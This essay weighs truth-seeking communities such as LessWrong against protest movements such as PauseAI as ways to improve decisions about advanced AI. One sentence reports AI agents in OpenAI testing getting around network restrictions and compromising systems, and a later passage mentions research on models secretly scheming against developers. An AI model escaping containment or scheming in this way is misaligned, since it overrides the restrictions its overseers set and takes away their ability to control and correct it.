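# Truth-seeking norms or movement growth: two strategies for better decisions about high-stakes technologies

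## Two strategies and the communities that argue about them

Communities that want society to make better decisions about a dangerous technology tend to follow one of two strategies. In the truth-seeking strategy, members hold themselves to high standards of reasoning and tell key decision-makers what they find. In the movement strategy, members recruit many supporters to press decision-makers to act, through their numbers, votes and protests. Both strategies aim to influence the same people, namely the legislators, officials, company leaders and senior researchers whose choices directly shape the technology. The argument over which strategy to follow could arise with any such technology, but it is unusually explicit among people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence, some of whom have spent years debating whether they should be a movement.

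### Two chains of steps

A theory of change describes the steps by which a group expects its activity to produce the result it wants. Planners usually write one backwards. *What is Theory of Change?*, a primer, describes how to start from the long-term goal, list every condition that must hold before anyone can reach it, and only then choose activities that would bring those conditions about. This forces planners to spell out the intermediate steps, which enthusiasts tend to skip. Each link between steps is a separate claim about the world, and if one is false, years of hard work can fail to produce the result.

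The truth-seeking strategy, written out this way, runs as follows:

1. Members keep high epistemic norms, meaning shared rules for forming and stating beliefs, such as saying how sure one is and welcoming criticism.
2. Because of those norms, they come to understand the technology and its dangers better than other people do.
3. They pass that understanding to decision-makers.
4. The decision-makers, now better informed, make better decisions.

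The movement strategy has a different middle:

1. Members recruit widely.
2. The growing numbers raise the issue's salience, which is how much it matters to people compared with other issues (as distinct from what they think about it).
3. Decision-makers feel the pressure in votes, protests and bad publicity.
4. They act, and the decisions improve.

80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a call to action from an organisation best known for career advice, sets out almost every step of the movement chain. It argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, so there is little need to change their opinion, but the issue is not salient enough to them. It also argues that politicians fear public opinion, especially being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about, and would act if voters cared more and told them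 so.

The two strategies assume different causes of bad decisions. If decision-makers don't understand the problem, they need better information. If they understand it well enough but have no reason to act, information will do little and pressure might do a lot. Neither strategy provides everything it depends on, since advice works only if decision-makers listen to it, and pressure helps only if someone has worked out what to push for.

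### The communities

The rationalist community is the network around the forum LessWrong, devoted to better reasoning and, for many members, to the risks of AI. Both interests trace back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky grew frustrated with how people on an early mailing list reasoned, turned to AI safety research, made less progress than he had hoped, and then set out to teach the reasoning skills that such research would require. The forum therefore began with the theory that if people learned to think well, some of them would solve the problem of AI safety.

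Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started a group blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2006. LessWrong followed in early 2009, with Yudkowsky's essays as its first material. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, at more than 15,000 page views a day, and then many of the core writers left for their own blogs and organisations. By 2015 activity had shrunk to a fraction of what it had been, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) notes that some people declared the site dead. A full-time team relaunched it in late 2017 and in 2021 became Lightcone Infrastructure, which now also runs a conference campus in Berkeley. The slump shows a risk of small communities, since a forum that depends on a few very good writers can empty out when they leave.

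Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways of doing the most good, and acts on them. It took shape in Oxford around 2009 to 2011 and shared many readers and staff with LessWrong, but unlike LessWrong, it had university groups, large conferences and a wealthy funder, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). In 2019, *Should rationality be a movement?* recorded an argument over whether rationalists should organise in the same way. EA's growth also tied its reputation to its most prominent donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried. When his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, people who had never heard of EA learned of it through the scandal.

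The AI safety community drew people and money from both. It consists of researchers, policy workers, funders and campaigners trying to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, and for most of its history the researchers shaped its culture. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and MIRI were among its early bases. The community's audience changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and public figures, including executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

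MIRI, whose founder Yudkowsky also started a forum for careful reasoning, shows how far a group can move toward movement growth. By 2023–2024 its leaders had concluded that human extinction was the default result of further AI development, and they shifted their priorities to governance and public communication. According to *Open Thread 451* on Astral Codex Ten, a leading rationalist blog, MIRI was collecting pledges in September 2026 for a march on Washington that would go ahead if 100,000 people signed.

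Campaign groups had started earlier, and their London protests have clearly grown, though crowd estimates are rough. PauseAI, which activists set up in 2023 to call for a pause in developing the most capable AI systems, drew about 20 people to a protest in May 2024, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). A protest in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen. In February 2026 an estimated 300 people joined a march that PauseAI held with Pull the Plug, a new British group, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. On 21 November 2026 PauseAI's British branch drew roughly 1,000, according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026), though Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported only "hundreds". All of these crowds were tiny compared with London's large marches for other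 causes.

News drove much of the growth. In July 2026, AI agents in internal testing at OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. According to an October 2026 Guardian report, which survives in a repost as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the July incident and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's resignation. That month American campaigners held a nationwide protest calling on Congress to regulate AI, which KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered from outside OpenAI's headquarters.

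The campaigners are also divided among themselves. PauseAI's global and American organisations split acrimoniously in 2026. Morgan (2026), in *Inside the AI resistance*, traces another group, Stop AI, to two activists who met through PauseAI and wanted to use the direct action that PauseAI forbids. Scholars of social movements call such an offshoot a radical flank, the part of a movement with more extreme demands or tactics, which may help or harm its moderates. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, judges grassroots groups very underfunded compared with the rest of the field. Gates founded one of these groups, and so has both relevant experience and a stake in the matter.

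### Accuracy or size, insiders or the public

People who argue about the two strategies often conflate two choices. The first is whether a community prioritizes precision or recruitment when a precise claim would put off recruits. The second is whether it addresses the few people who make the decisions or everyone else. These choices can be combined in four ways.

| | Addresses decision-makers | Addresses the public |
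|---|---|---|
| **Protects accuracy** | Balsa Research | *AI 2027* |
| **Protects size** | Stop the AI Race | Pull the Plug |

Balsa Research, a tiny policy group with ties to the rationalist community, is a nearly pure example of the truth-seeking strategy. Its main project, which has nothing to do with AI, is to reform the Jones Act, the 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) describes Balsa as mostly a one-person operation from June 2023 until May 2026. In late 2025 it analysed two months of tracking data for all 93 eligible ships. When the government waived the law for petroleum products in March 2026, Balsa could check the effects. Dozens of foreign tankers entered the trade, and every American ship stayed fully employed. Balsa now has an analyst in Washington to present such findings to the people who write the law.

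In April 2025, a small team of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how very powerful AI might arrive, on a website anyone could read. LessWrong belongs in the same cell. Anyone can read it, but the moderators reject much of what newcomers submit.

On 11 July 2026, about 400 people joined Stop the AI Race's march to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reported. Some signs were about extinction and others said "Stop slop", and marchers also complained about rents and job losses. But the organisers made only one demand, that chief executives publicly commit to pausing development of the most advanced models if every other major lab credibly does the same.

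Pull the Plug recruits from the general public and wants the public to make decisions about AI. Its *About Us* calls on the British government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and then make binding decisions. Amnesty International, Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK supported the group's march on 5 December 2026, according to Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), and campaigners against local data centres joined in. Few of those organisations would describe AI the way LessWrong does.

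Real groups don't always fit neatly into the table's categories. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441* advertised the July march to its rationalist readers and told them to expect about half the crowd to come from their own circle and half from groups opposed to data centres. ControlAI, a campaign group, briefs legislators and also asks the public to write to them. A more contentious case is Irreplaceable, which recruited students to lead walkouts at more than 100 American colleges in October 2026. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, a hostile piece, reported that Irreplaceable paid organisers $2,000 a week and that one of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement. A critic cited in the piece took this as a sign that the grassroots were fake, but the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that some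 of the same people now work on both strategies at once and that the campaign's donors are undisclosed.

Advocates of selective growth take a middle position. They would let a community expand, but only through channels and at a pace that preserve its ideas and norms.

### Why high stakes sharpen the choice

Any cause faces these choices, but getting them wrong is more serious with a technology like advanced AI, partly because the mistakes may be permanent. A government can suspend part of the century-old Jones Act to see what happens without it. Nobody could count on being able to withdraw superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at practically everything, after a year's trial. In late 2026, Rodriguez warned in *It's still up to us in 2027* that a "point of no return" could come within 12 to 18 months, when companies might have models that are smarter than people in every way and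 that nobody could control or switch off.

Advocates of truth-seeking norms can argue that if society gets only one attempt at a decision, a confident campaign for the wrong policy could do lasting harm. Those who favor movement growth can reply that if the decision is due next year, a community still refining its estimates may finish too late to influence it.

The facts are also in dispute, and opinions about them can change quickly. Rodriguez cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier in 2026 thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but later that year suggested that AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months. Opinions that change this quickly are hard to build a public campaign on, and not much easier to use in a briefing for ministers.

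A small number of people make the key choices. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand technical experts are able to pursue superintelligence, using machines that come from a handful of factories. Astral Codex Ten reported that in September 2026 four men who run AI companies agreed to "pace the frontier", meaning to develop the most advanced systems more slowly and carefully. There are also few advisers. Leicht, in *The Flood*, describes AI safety policy work in Washington as relying on a handful of advocacy organisations. When so few people decide, a good briefing to the right twenty of them could achieve more than a large march. But Pull the Plug's members object to this concentration of decision-making, and they would hardly accept better-informed executives as the remedy.

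### Where the strategies part

Nearly everyone in this argument wants better decisions about high-stakes technologies. They disagree about how to get them, including whether growth weakens a community's norms. If newcomers can absorb the norms as fast as they arrive, a community that stays small gives up influence unnecessarily. Otherwise, a growing community may lose the understanding it set out to spread.

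Another question is whether information or pressure changes decisions. The answer might be different for a junior minister who has never thought about AI than for a chief executive who has thought about it a great deal.

People also disagree about whether simple messages lead to good policy. "Pause AI" is a short slogan, but a workable pause needs definitions, inspectors and probably China's agreement. It is unclear how many of these requirements a protest movement can convey, or needs to.

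The last disagreement is a moral one about whether understanding the technology better than anyone else would give a small group, or the officials and executives it advises, the right to make a decision that could affect everyone alive.

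## The case for putting truth-seeking first

People who would put truth-seeking first rarely think that public support is worthless. They think that a community which reasons unusually well has something scarce, and that chasing support would cost it more than the support is worth. Spelled out, their argument has four premises:

1. The problems are so hard that a few excellent thinkers will do more to solve them than many supporters.
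2. Good judgement depends on a group's culture, and political work corrodes that culture.
3. A group that has damaged its culture can't easily restore it.
4. Decision-makers eventually turn to people who have been right.

If only the first premise were true, a community could leave its best researchers to their work and send everyone else out to campaign. The second and third premises rule that out because they imply that the campaigners would change the culture the researchers depend on. Without the fourth, the community could be right about everything without anyone acting on its conclusions.

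### Raising the waterline

The strategy grew out of a hope of improving everyone's reasoning. Yudkowsky's *Raising the Sanity Waterline* (2009) uses religious belief as its main example. He considered it an error, and argued that even if it vanished overnight, the weak reasoning behind it would remain. So he asked readers to design a course that never mentions or hints at religion, yet leaves its students less religious five years later than a control group. His own syllabus included what counts as evidence, how to tell a real explanation from one that merely stops people asking, and how to resist pressure to conform. He thought that if teachers raised the general standard of reasoning (the waterline) far enough, particular errors would sink below it without anyone attacking them.

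The same reasoning applies to dangerous technologies. A campaigner attacks one bad AI policy, while a teacher of general reasoning hopes that fewer people will fall for bad policies of any kind. But in Yudkowsky's puzzle, the course succeeds if the students come to agree with the teacher about religion, and a campaigner would measure success in much the same way. A fairer test would be whether the students' beliefs turn out to be true.

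By 2019 some rationalists were defending a narrower aim, which was to protect the few places where the standard was already high.

### The 2019 exchange

In June of that year Chris Leong posted *Should rationality be a movement?*, a record of a conversation with two rationalists whose views Leong merged into one. Leong had suggested that EA was outperforming the rationalists partly because it had an organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, that worked on building a movement. Leong felt as if half the people at some EA conferences wanted to work on AI safety.

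The two rationalists replied that most of the progress in AI safety had come from small groups. They credited Yudkowsky, more than EA, with influencing *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, which persuaded many academics to take the danger seriously. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom had written for a casual audience. Slate Star Codex, the predecessor of Astral Codex Ten, had won praise from leading intellectuals even though its only author had deliberately limited the growth of its community. They said the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, had been crucial in developing one of the founders of the Future of Life Institute, whose Asilomar conference set off a wave of safety research. CFAR's mentors and alumni made up about half of Open Philanthropy's recent hires, while 80,000 Hours, despite having a large pool of EAs to draw on, had supplied people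 for roles such as operations but no researchers.

The two chose these examples to defend a position and left out small groups that achieved nothing. People who seek out a reasoning workshop may be the sort a research funder would have hired anyway, which would weaken even the hiring figure, the example that sounds most solid.

Some advocates of putting truth-seeking first also asked whether a small team of elite researchers or a much larger group of science enthusiasts would be more likely to build a nuclear bomb. The comparison only partly supports their case. The Manhattan Project needed more than 100,000 workers as well as its famous physicists, and the physicists didn't get to decide how the bomb was used. A small group of experts may well be better at solving a technical problem than a larger, less skilled group, but someone still has to get the solution adopted.

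Leong answered that it was too early to judge, and that some fraction of a very large number of enthusiasts would become successful researchers, which would be a clear gain unless many of the others did serious harm. The two thought Leong underestimated how hard it was to contribute to AI safety research, so the fraction would be small and targeted outreach would work better. Leong countered that EAs were much better than average at good-faith discussion, had thought more about strategy and priorities, and benefited from knowing one another. This part of the disagreement depends on the size of the fraction, but neither side gave a number for it.

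The rationalists then argued that becoming a movement had already made EA compromise on truth, in four steps:

1. A group that wants impact wants to grow, so it has to protect its reputation and seek social status.
2. It therefore courts high-status people, for instance with major speaking slots at conferences, even when they aren't rigorous thinkers.
3. It distances itself from low-status people, including some whose ideas deserve attention, and everyone else starts to speak more guardedly.
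4. Its money and status attract people who want those things more than the mission, and they try to steer the group's conclusions toward whatever benefits them.

These steps are plausible, but not all of them depend on a movement's size. One commenter noted that the rationalists' own conference, the Singularity Summit, had taken a similar attitude to high-status speakers. The last step depends more on money than on membership, since a group of fifty people funded by a billionaire will also attract opportunists. The rationalists' argument therefore applies to wealth and ambition as much as to recruitment.

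One commenter also said that most EAs lacked a deep commitment to fixing the problem rather than seeming to fix it. Another said this completely contradicted their experience, in which EAs were the most committed people of all and rationalists more often wanted to improve their own lives.

Leong's last reply was that even if all of this was true, EA still gave serious people a pool to recruit from. A commenter objected that attracting more potential converts to a culture doesn't answer the complaint that popularity is destroying it, and asked, "What culture?" Leong admitted to being unhappy with the reply and deleted it.

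Suppose a community of 200 people includes 20 excellent researchers and gains another 40 by growing to 2,000. On Leong's view, it now has 60. The critics think the original 20 did excellent work because of how the 200 talked to one another, so a community of 2,000 people who talk differently may soon have fewer than 20. Which view is right depends on how much newcomers change a community's habits, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

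### The 2024 argument over who belongs

People argued over the third step in 2024, after the forecasting conference Manifest hosted guests whom many effective altruists considered racist. Some wanted a community whose members say what they think is true without worrying about public relations. Others said that associating with such guests drove away the kind, ambitious people effective altruism needed. One participant argued that the community lacked the political skill for power struggles over AI and should specialise in truth-seeking instead. Another replied that a perfect plan for AI safety would achieve nothing if its authors had no influence.

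Openness and truth can conflict, though both camps tended to treat them as the same thing. If one speaker says that women are bad at abstract thought, women are less likely to speak next, and the group loses what they would have said. So even a community that cared only about truth would need to exclude some people, and it couldn't decide whom by appealing to truth-seeking alone. But many ideas that effective altruists now value, including the risk from AI, once sounded disreputable, and a community that had guarded its image more closely might have dropped them.

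### Small trades of sanity for power

Two years before the Manifest dispute, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez urged about half of all alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, to work on "buying time" instead. They meant slowing AI development to give others longer to solve the alignment problem. They mostly wanted to persuade insiders, through conferences with AI companies' staff, tests that could reveal dangerous behaviour, and papers that made theoretical worries concrete.

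In a comment on the post, Oliver Habryka, who led the relaunch of LessWrong and runs Lightcone Infrastructure, wrote that the world would get a lot worse if more people took this advice. He expected that a community that spent most of its time on something close to political advocacy "would very quickly go insane". It seemed much safer to him to organise people around shared standards of reasoning and questions they were all still confused about. He was especially worried about young people, who he thought should not spend their first few years in the field convincing others.

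Several of Habryka's other reasons also concerned honesty. Advocates are tempted to exaggerate or lie to gain power, and doing so alienates people of integrity and muddles the field's concepts, even in the advocates' own minds. Researchers who wanted the attention of machine-learning academics had already distorted their arguments to fit the format of machine-learning papers, leaving readers confused about what makes AI safe.

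His other reasons were claims about consequences. He wrote that telling people how powerful AI will be mostly makes them want to help build it, and that talented people who had joined AI companies to gain influence had mainly sped up those companies. He also expected vague concern about safety to turn into a fight over who controls AI. He cited the environmentalists who led the opposition to nuclear power as an earlier example of a movement that achieved the opposite of its aims.

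Habryka called the comment a quick rant and said he had probably put some of it too strongly. He thought buying time might be the best use of his own time, but the prospect of a community of 10,000 people all attempting it terrified him.

Habryka worried about persuasion becoming a group's main activity, whoever the audience is. His objection can't apply only to mass movements, because Larsen and colleagues mostly proposed talking to insiders. A think tank that lobbies ministers all day would run much the same risk as a protest group, so the truth-seeking strategy is different from quiet lobbying.

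Another reader asked why, with the world at stake, the community couldn't sacrifice a little integrity to win power and go back to normal once it had solved the problem. Habryka gave four answers:

- If AI transforms the world gradually, events will become at least as chaotic as they were during COVID, and clear thinking will matter more than ever. He thought rationalists had noticed the pandemic early but then stayed locked down for too long and too strictly.
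- Somebody still has to solve the alignment problem, and people who think a little less clearly about it tend to slide into work that makes AI more powerful.
- A community with billions of dollars and thousands of bright young people will attract others who want to redirect them. Members who notice one another reasoning badly lose trust, and a group without trust is easier to exploit.
- People who have become slightly less sane care slightly less about their sanity, so the next trade comes more easily.

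The last answer draws on a thought experiment in which Gandhi accepts money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder. Each pill makes him less reluctant to take the next. He may end up a murderer through a series of deals that each seemed acceptable at the time, though he would have refused the whole series at the start. A community might begin the same process with a small exaggeration in a press release.

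This is a good reason not to trust a promise to return to normal later, since the people who have to keep it will have changed. It doesn't show that every compromise leads to collapse, because a group could set a limit in advance and give outsiders the power to enforce it. Another commenter made the more practical argument that people give power to those they trust not to abuse it. If so, giving up honesty to gain influence may be a mistake even for someone who only wants influence.

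Habryka was a critical reader of AI governance papers and had little evidence beyond his own experience. He said that when a point in one of these papers confused him, the explanation was often that the author didn't believe it but thought it politically useful to say, and that this had happened more often than he had learned anything from such papers. His account matches the damage that the second premise predicts.

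The follow-up post by the same three writers, *Ways to buy time*, accepted many of Habryka's concerns and told readers to understand them deeply before trying this kind of work, but still encouraged more people to consider it. One commenter on the original post argued that people who work on strategy eventually have to operate among others who aren't speaking honestly. The commenter sensibly suggested that they first train somewhere more honest, then keep spending enough time there to stay sane. On that view, a truth-seeking community is a home base for people who do politics and needn't keep all its members out of politics.

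### What LessWrong achieves, according to Lightcone

In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure appealed for about $2 million to get through the following year. It said the best way it knew to improve the world was to help more people realise that AI would be a big deal, probably soon, and to inform important decision-makers about the likely consequences of their plans. LessWrong's role is to develop ideas that reach those decision-makers, either on the site or through other writing it inspires.

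Lightcone reported almost twice as many users in 2025 as in the year before and about 65% more activity. It also judged that LessWrong's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI developers, which it listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. Its other evidence came from what prominent people had said:

- Dominic Cummings, who was Boris Johnson's chief adviser at the start of the pandemic, described how a LessWrong post had affected the British government's response to COVID.
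- Matt Clifford, who helped to prepare Britain's 2023 AI summit, found that officials, companies and academics in China sorted the risks much as a LessWrong post would.
- Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, thought that Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, might have had the best record of anyone at anticipating AI since about 2019.

This is decent evidence that important people encounter LessWrong's ideas, but much weaker evidence that they make better decisions as a result. Clifford said he didn't know how much of the resemblance was causal. The count of company leaders is even harder to interpret, because all of them are racing to build the technology that many LessWrong writers fear. In 2022 Habryka warned that telling people how powerful AI would be mostly made them want to build it. If that is what happened to some of these executives, LessWrong influenced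 them a great deal and made things worse by its own standards. Lightcone acknowledged that traffic doesn't matter unless the ideas reach influential people and improve their decisions.

Lightcone was also unsure whether LessWrong makes its readers saner. It said that online forums can improve or damage people's judgement, and that LessWrong has its own flame wars and tribal dynamics. Instead of measuring the effect directly, it asked whether the site's users had paid attention early to things that later proved important, and listed AI, deep learning, cryptocurrency, the COVID pandemic and the replication crisis (the discovery that many published findings in psychology and other fields don't hold up). Lightcone rightly called this an imperfect proxy. The list is impressive, but it includes only successes. When thousands of people discuss hundreds of speculative ideas, they will be early on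 some of them, so to judge the site's record we would also need to know which ideas its users got excited about that came to nothing.

Teaching offers the clearest before-and-after comparison. According to Lightcone, an outsider in 2017 needed more than 200 hours to understand AI alignment from public writing, if they could do it at all. By 2020, the best material on LessWrong took 20 to 30 hours. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, wrote that the associated AI Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

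Lightcone also did more persuasion in 2025 than Habryka's warning might suggest. It helped market *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's book about extinction from AI. It also built the website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party should reform, although Lightcone regarded most partisan reports as close to propaganda. The report's team added a disclaimer that hiring Lightcone did not imply endorsement of its philosophy. These projects fit Habryka's belief that a few careful people should do such work, but they could equally be the first small trades he warned about, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

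### Do the norms make people more accurate?

The Good Judgment Project is the closest real counterpart to Yudkowsky's imagined course, which had a control group. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania entered it in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. They recruited thousands of volunteers to put probabilities on geopolitical events. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive a short training in probabilistic reasoning or none, and to work alone or in teams that discussed their reasons. Both the training and the teamwork improved accuracy. The researchers then placed the top 2% of forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, in elite teams, which did better still.

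The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest version is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters lower their average over many questions by saying what they really believe, since exaggerated confidence and excessive caution both raise it. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives scores for pooled forecasts of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for regular forecasters, a difference of about a quarter. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues also found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could separate events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably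 as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead.

The randomised comparisons are the best evidence for the truth-seeking strategy, because they show that people become more accurate by using habits they can teach and practise together. The superforecasters' scores are weaker evidence about culture. As *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* points out, superforecasters are about 1.5% of a group of volunteers, and they were selected for their accuracy. Their success supports the premise that a few people are much better than the rest. Unlike most decisions about technology, tournament questions also have precise wording and a date on which everyone learns the answer.

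A much more relevant test was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a serious attempt to apply truth-seeking norms to catastrophic risk. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. About half were superforecasters and half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone and then joined online discussion groups with others of their own type. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy, and people typically put in dozens of hours.

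The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, but not on AI. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI advances that occurred, while experts had given 24.6%. Both groups were too sceptical, but the superforecasters were more sceptical despite their better general track record.

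The debates didn't bring people together either. Longterm Wiki puts the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Months of paid, structured argument barely narrowed this eightfold gap, although truth-seekers hope that honest people who share their reasons will tend to converge. A minister who asked "the best forecasters" for advice would have heard two very different answers.

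Other contests support the same conclusion. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how AI systems would score on standard tests. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress. Steinhardt's own predictions and those of Metaculus, an open forecasting site, were the best calibrated.

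The pattern continued after the technology sped up. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that figure by July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

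Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He attributed his early errors to half-expecting a recent acceleration to fade and to misreading progress on a percentage scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much improvement as one from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes. Truth-seeking norms are meant to encourage people to publish and correct their errors in this way, and a campaigner who had been equally wrong would have had less reason to do so publicly.

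These results don't show that the norms are useless. The questions about AI all depend heavily on the speed of progress, so a forecaster who misjudged it would get nearly all of them wrong. Anyone optimistic about AI would have looked wise over the same 18 months, including executives with products to sell. Some forecasts were accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median survey forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points.

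Superforecasters and rationalists are also different groups. Rationalists had argued for years that AI would be enormously important, and Todd rates *AI 2027*, which has close ties to their community, among the most accurate forecasts. The evidence probably means that good reasoning habits help, but don't make up for a lack of detailed knowledge about a fast-moving technology. This favours a community of specialists over one of talented generalists. The company leaders' strong results also count against the view that careful reasoning beats inside access.

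AI may soon change what such a community can offer. On ordinary forecasting questions, AI systems now equal or beat the best people, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A minister who wants a probability can get a good one cheaply without consulting the community. Conditional questions are harder, such as how a ban on some kinds of AI training would change the risk of disaster. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse, and experts still thought they trailed the top superforecasters. Policy choices depend on such questions, so for now careful human reasoners have an advantage where decision-makers most need help.

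### Insularity, deference and trust

Outsiders often object that the community evaluates its own work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how AI safety researchers, whom most academics long regarded as a fringe, built their own system of training, funding and publishing. Coefficient Giving alone had put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers, funders and company staff live and work close together in a few cities, and many are friends or partners. Some academics complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the journals and conferences that published them.

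The article's most worrying comparison is with researchers who tried to teach language to apes about fifty years ago. They badly wanted the apes to succeed and read too much into ambiguous behaviour. A group of scientists warned that research on AI "scheming", where a model secretly works against its developers, could go wrong in the same way, because most of the studies come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect dangerous AI. These critics took the danger seriously and wanted stronger evidence for it. Members of a community that rewards calibration and welcomes criticism can still share a mistake that none of them is likely to notice.

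Deference makes this worse. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. The rule keeps out a lot of bad writing, but it also lets existing members decide what good writing is. Even effective altruists, who have offered large cash prizes for the best criticism of their work, sometimes admit that harsh criticism is received better when it comes from someone famous.

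The insiders reply, persuasively, that academia was slow and wrong. Had Yudkowsky and Bostrom waited for peer reviewers to approve of their subject, the field might have started a decade later. Speed still matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest academic conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he compared to three years in most other fields.

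Whatever its merits for finding the truth, insularity is a serious problem for the premise that decision-makers come to people who have been right. Officials usually can't check a technical argument themselves, so they look at who is making it, and the community gave up the credentials and peer review that earn scientists much of their public trust. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal who shares many of the community's concerns, wrote that some of LessWrong's confident claims had led established researchers to dismiss its users as overconfident amateurs. A published track record like Todd's would help because a stranger can check it, but it would help least with the forecast of whether superintelligence will escape human control. Officials would most want to check that forecast, and by the time anyone could score it, it would be too late to act on it.

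## The case for growing a broad movement

Advocates of a broad movement argue that an official who believes a forecast about AI may still not act on it, because the people who decide about AI face commercial and geopolitical pressures that a good briefing doesn't remove. They say most voters already want more caution but care more about other issues. A large, organised movement can make AI a higher priority, they argue, but organising has to start before a crisis because there is no time to do it during one.

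### Convinced but unwilling

Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes give the fullest account of the problem in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Fournes is chief executive of PauseAI's global organisation, and da Rui is deputy director of its British branch. They imagine an expert giving a member of the European Parliament an excellent briefing on catastrophic risk from AI. The member more or less believes it but does nothing. Acting on it would mean opposing an industry whose money her government wants and taking a position before her colleagues have decided which side is safe, and her constituents never write to her about AI.

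In February 2026, at a conference PauseAI held in the Parliament, one member, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the campaigners and asked for more public support. This is weak evidence, because politicians who tell campaigners they would help if more voters cared may just be politely turning them down.

Fournes used to work in quantitative finance and compares politicians to fund managers. Clients usually forgive a manager for losing money when the whole market falls, but not for losing it alone. A politician who backs an unusual policy also risks being wrong alone, and a visible movement reduces that risk. If Fournes is right, some politicians already agree in private and would say so publicly once enough respectable people had done the same.

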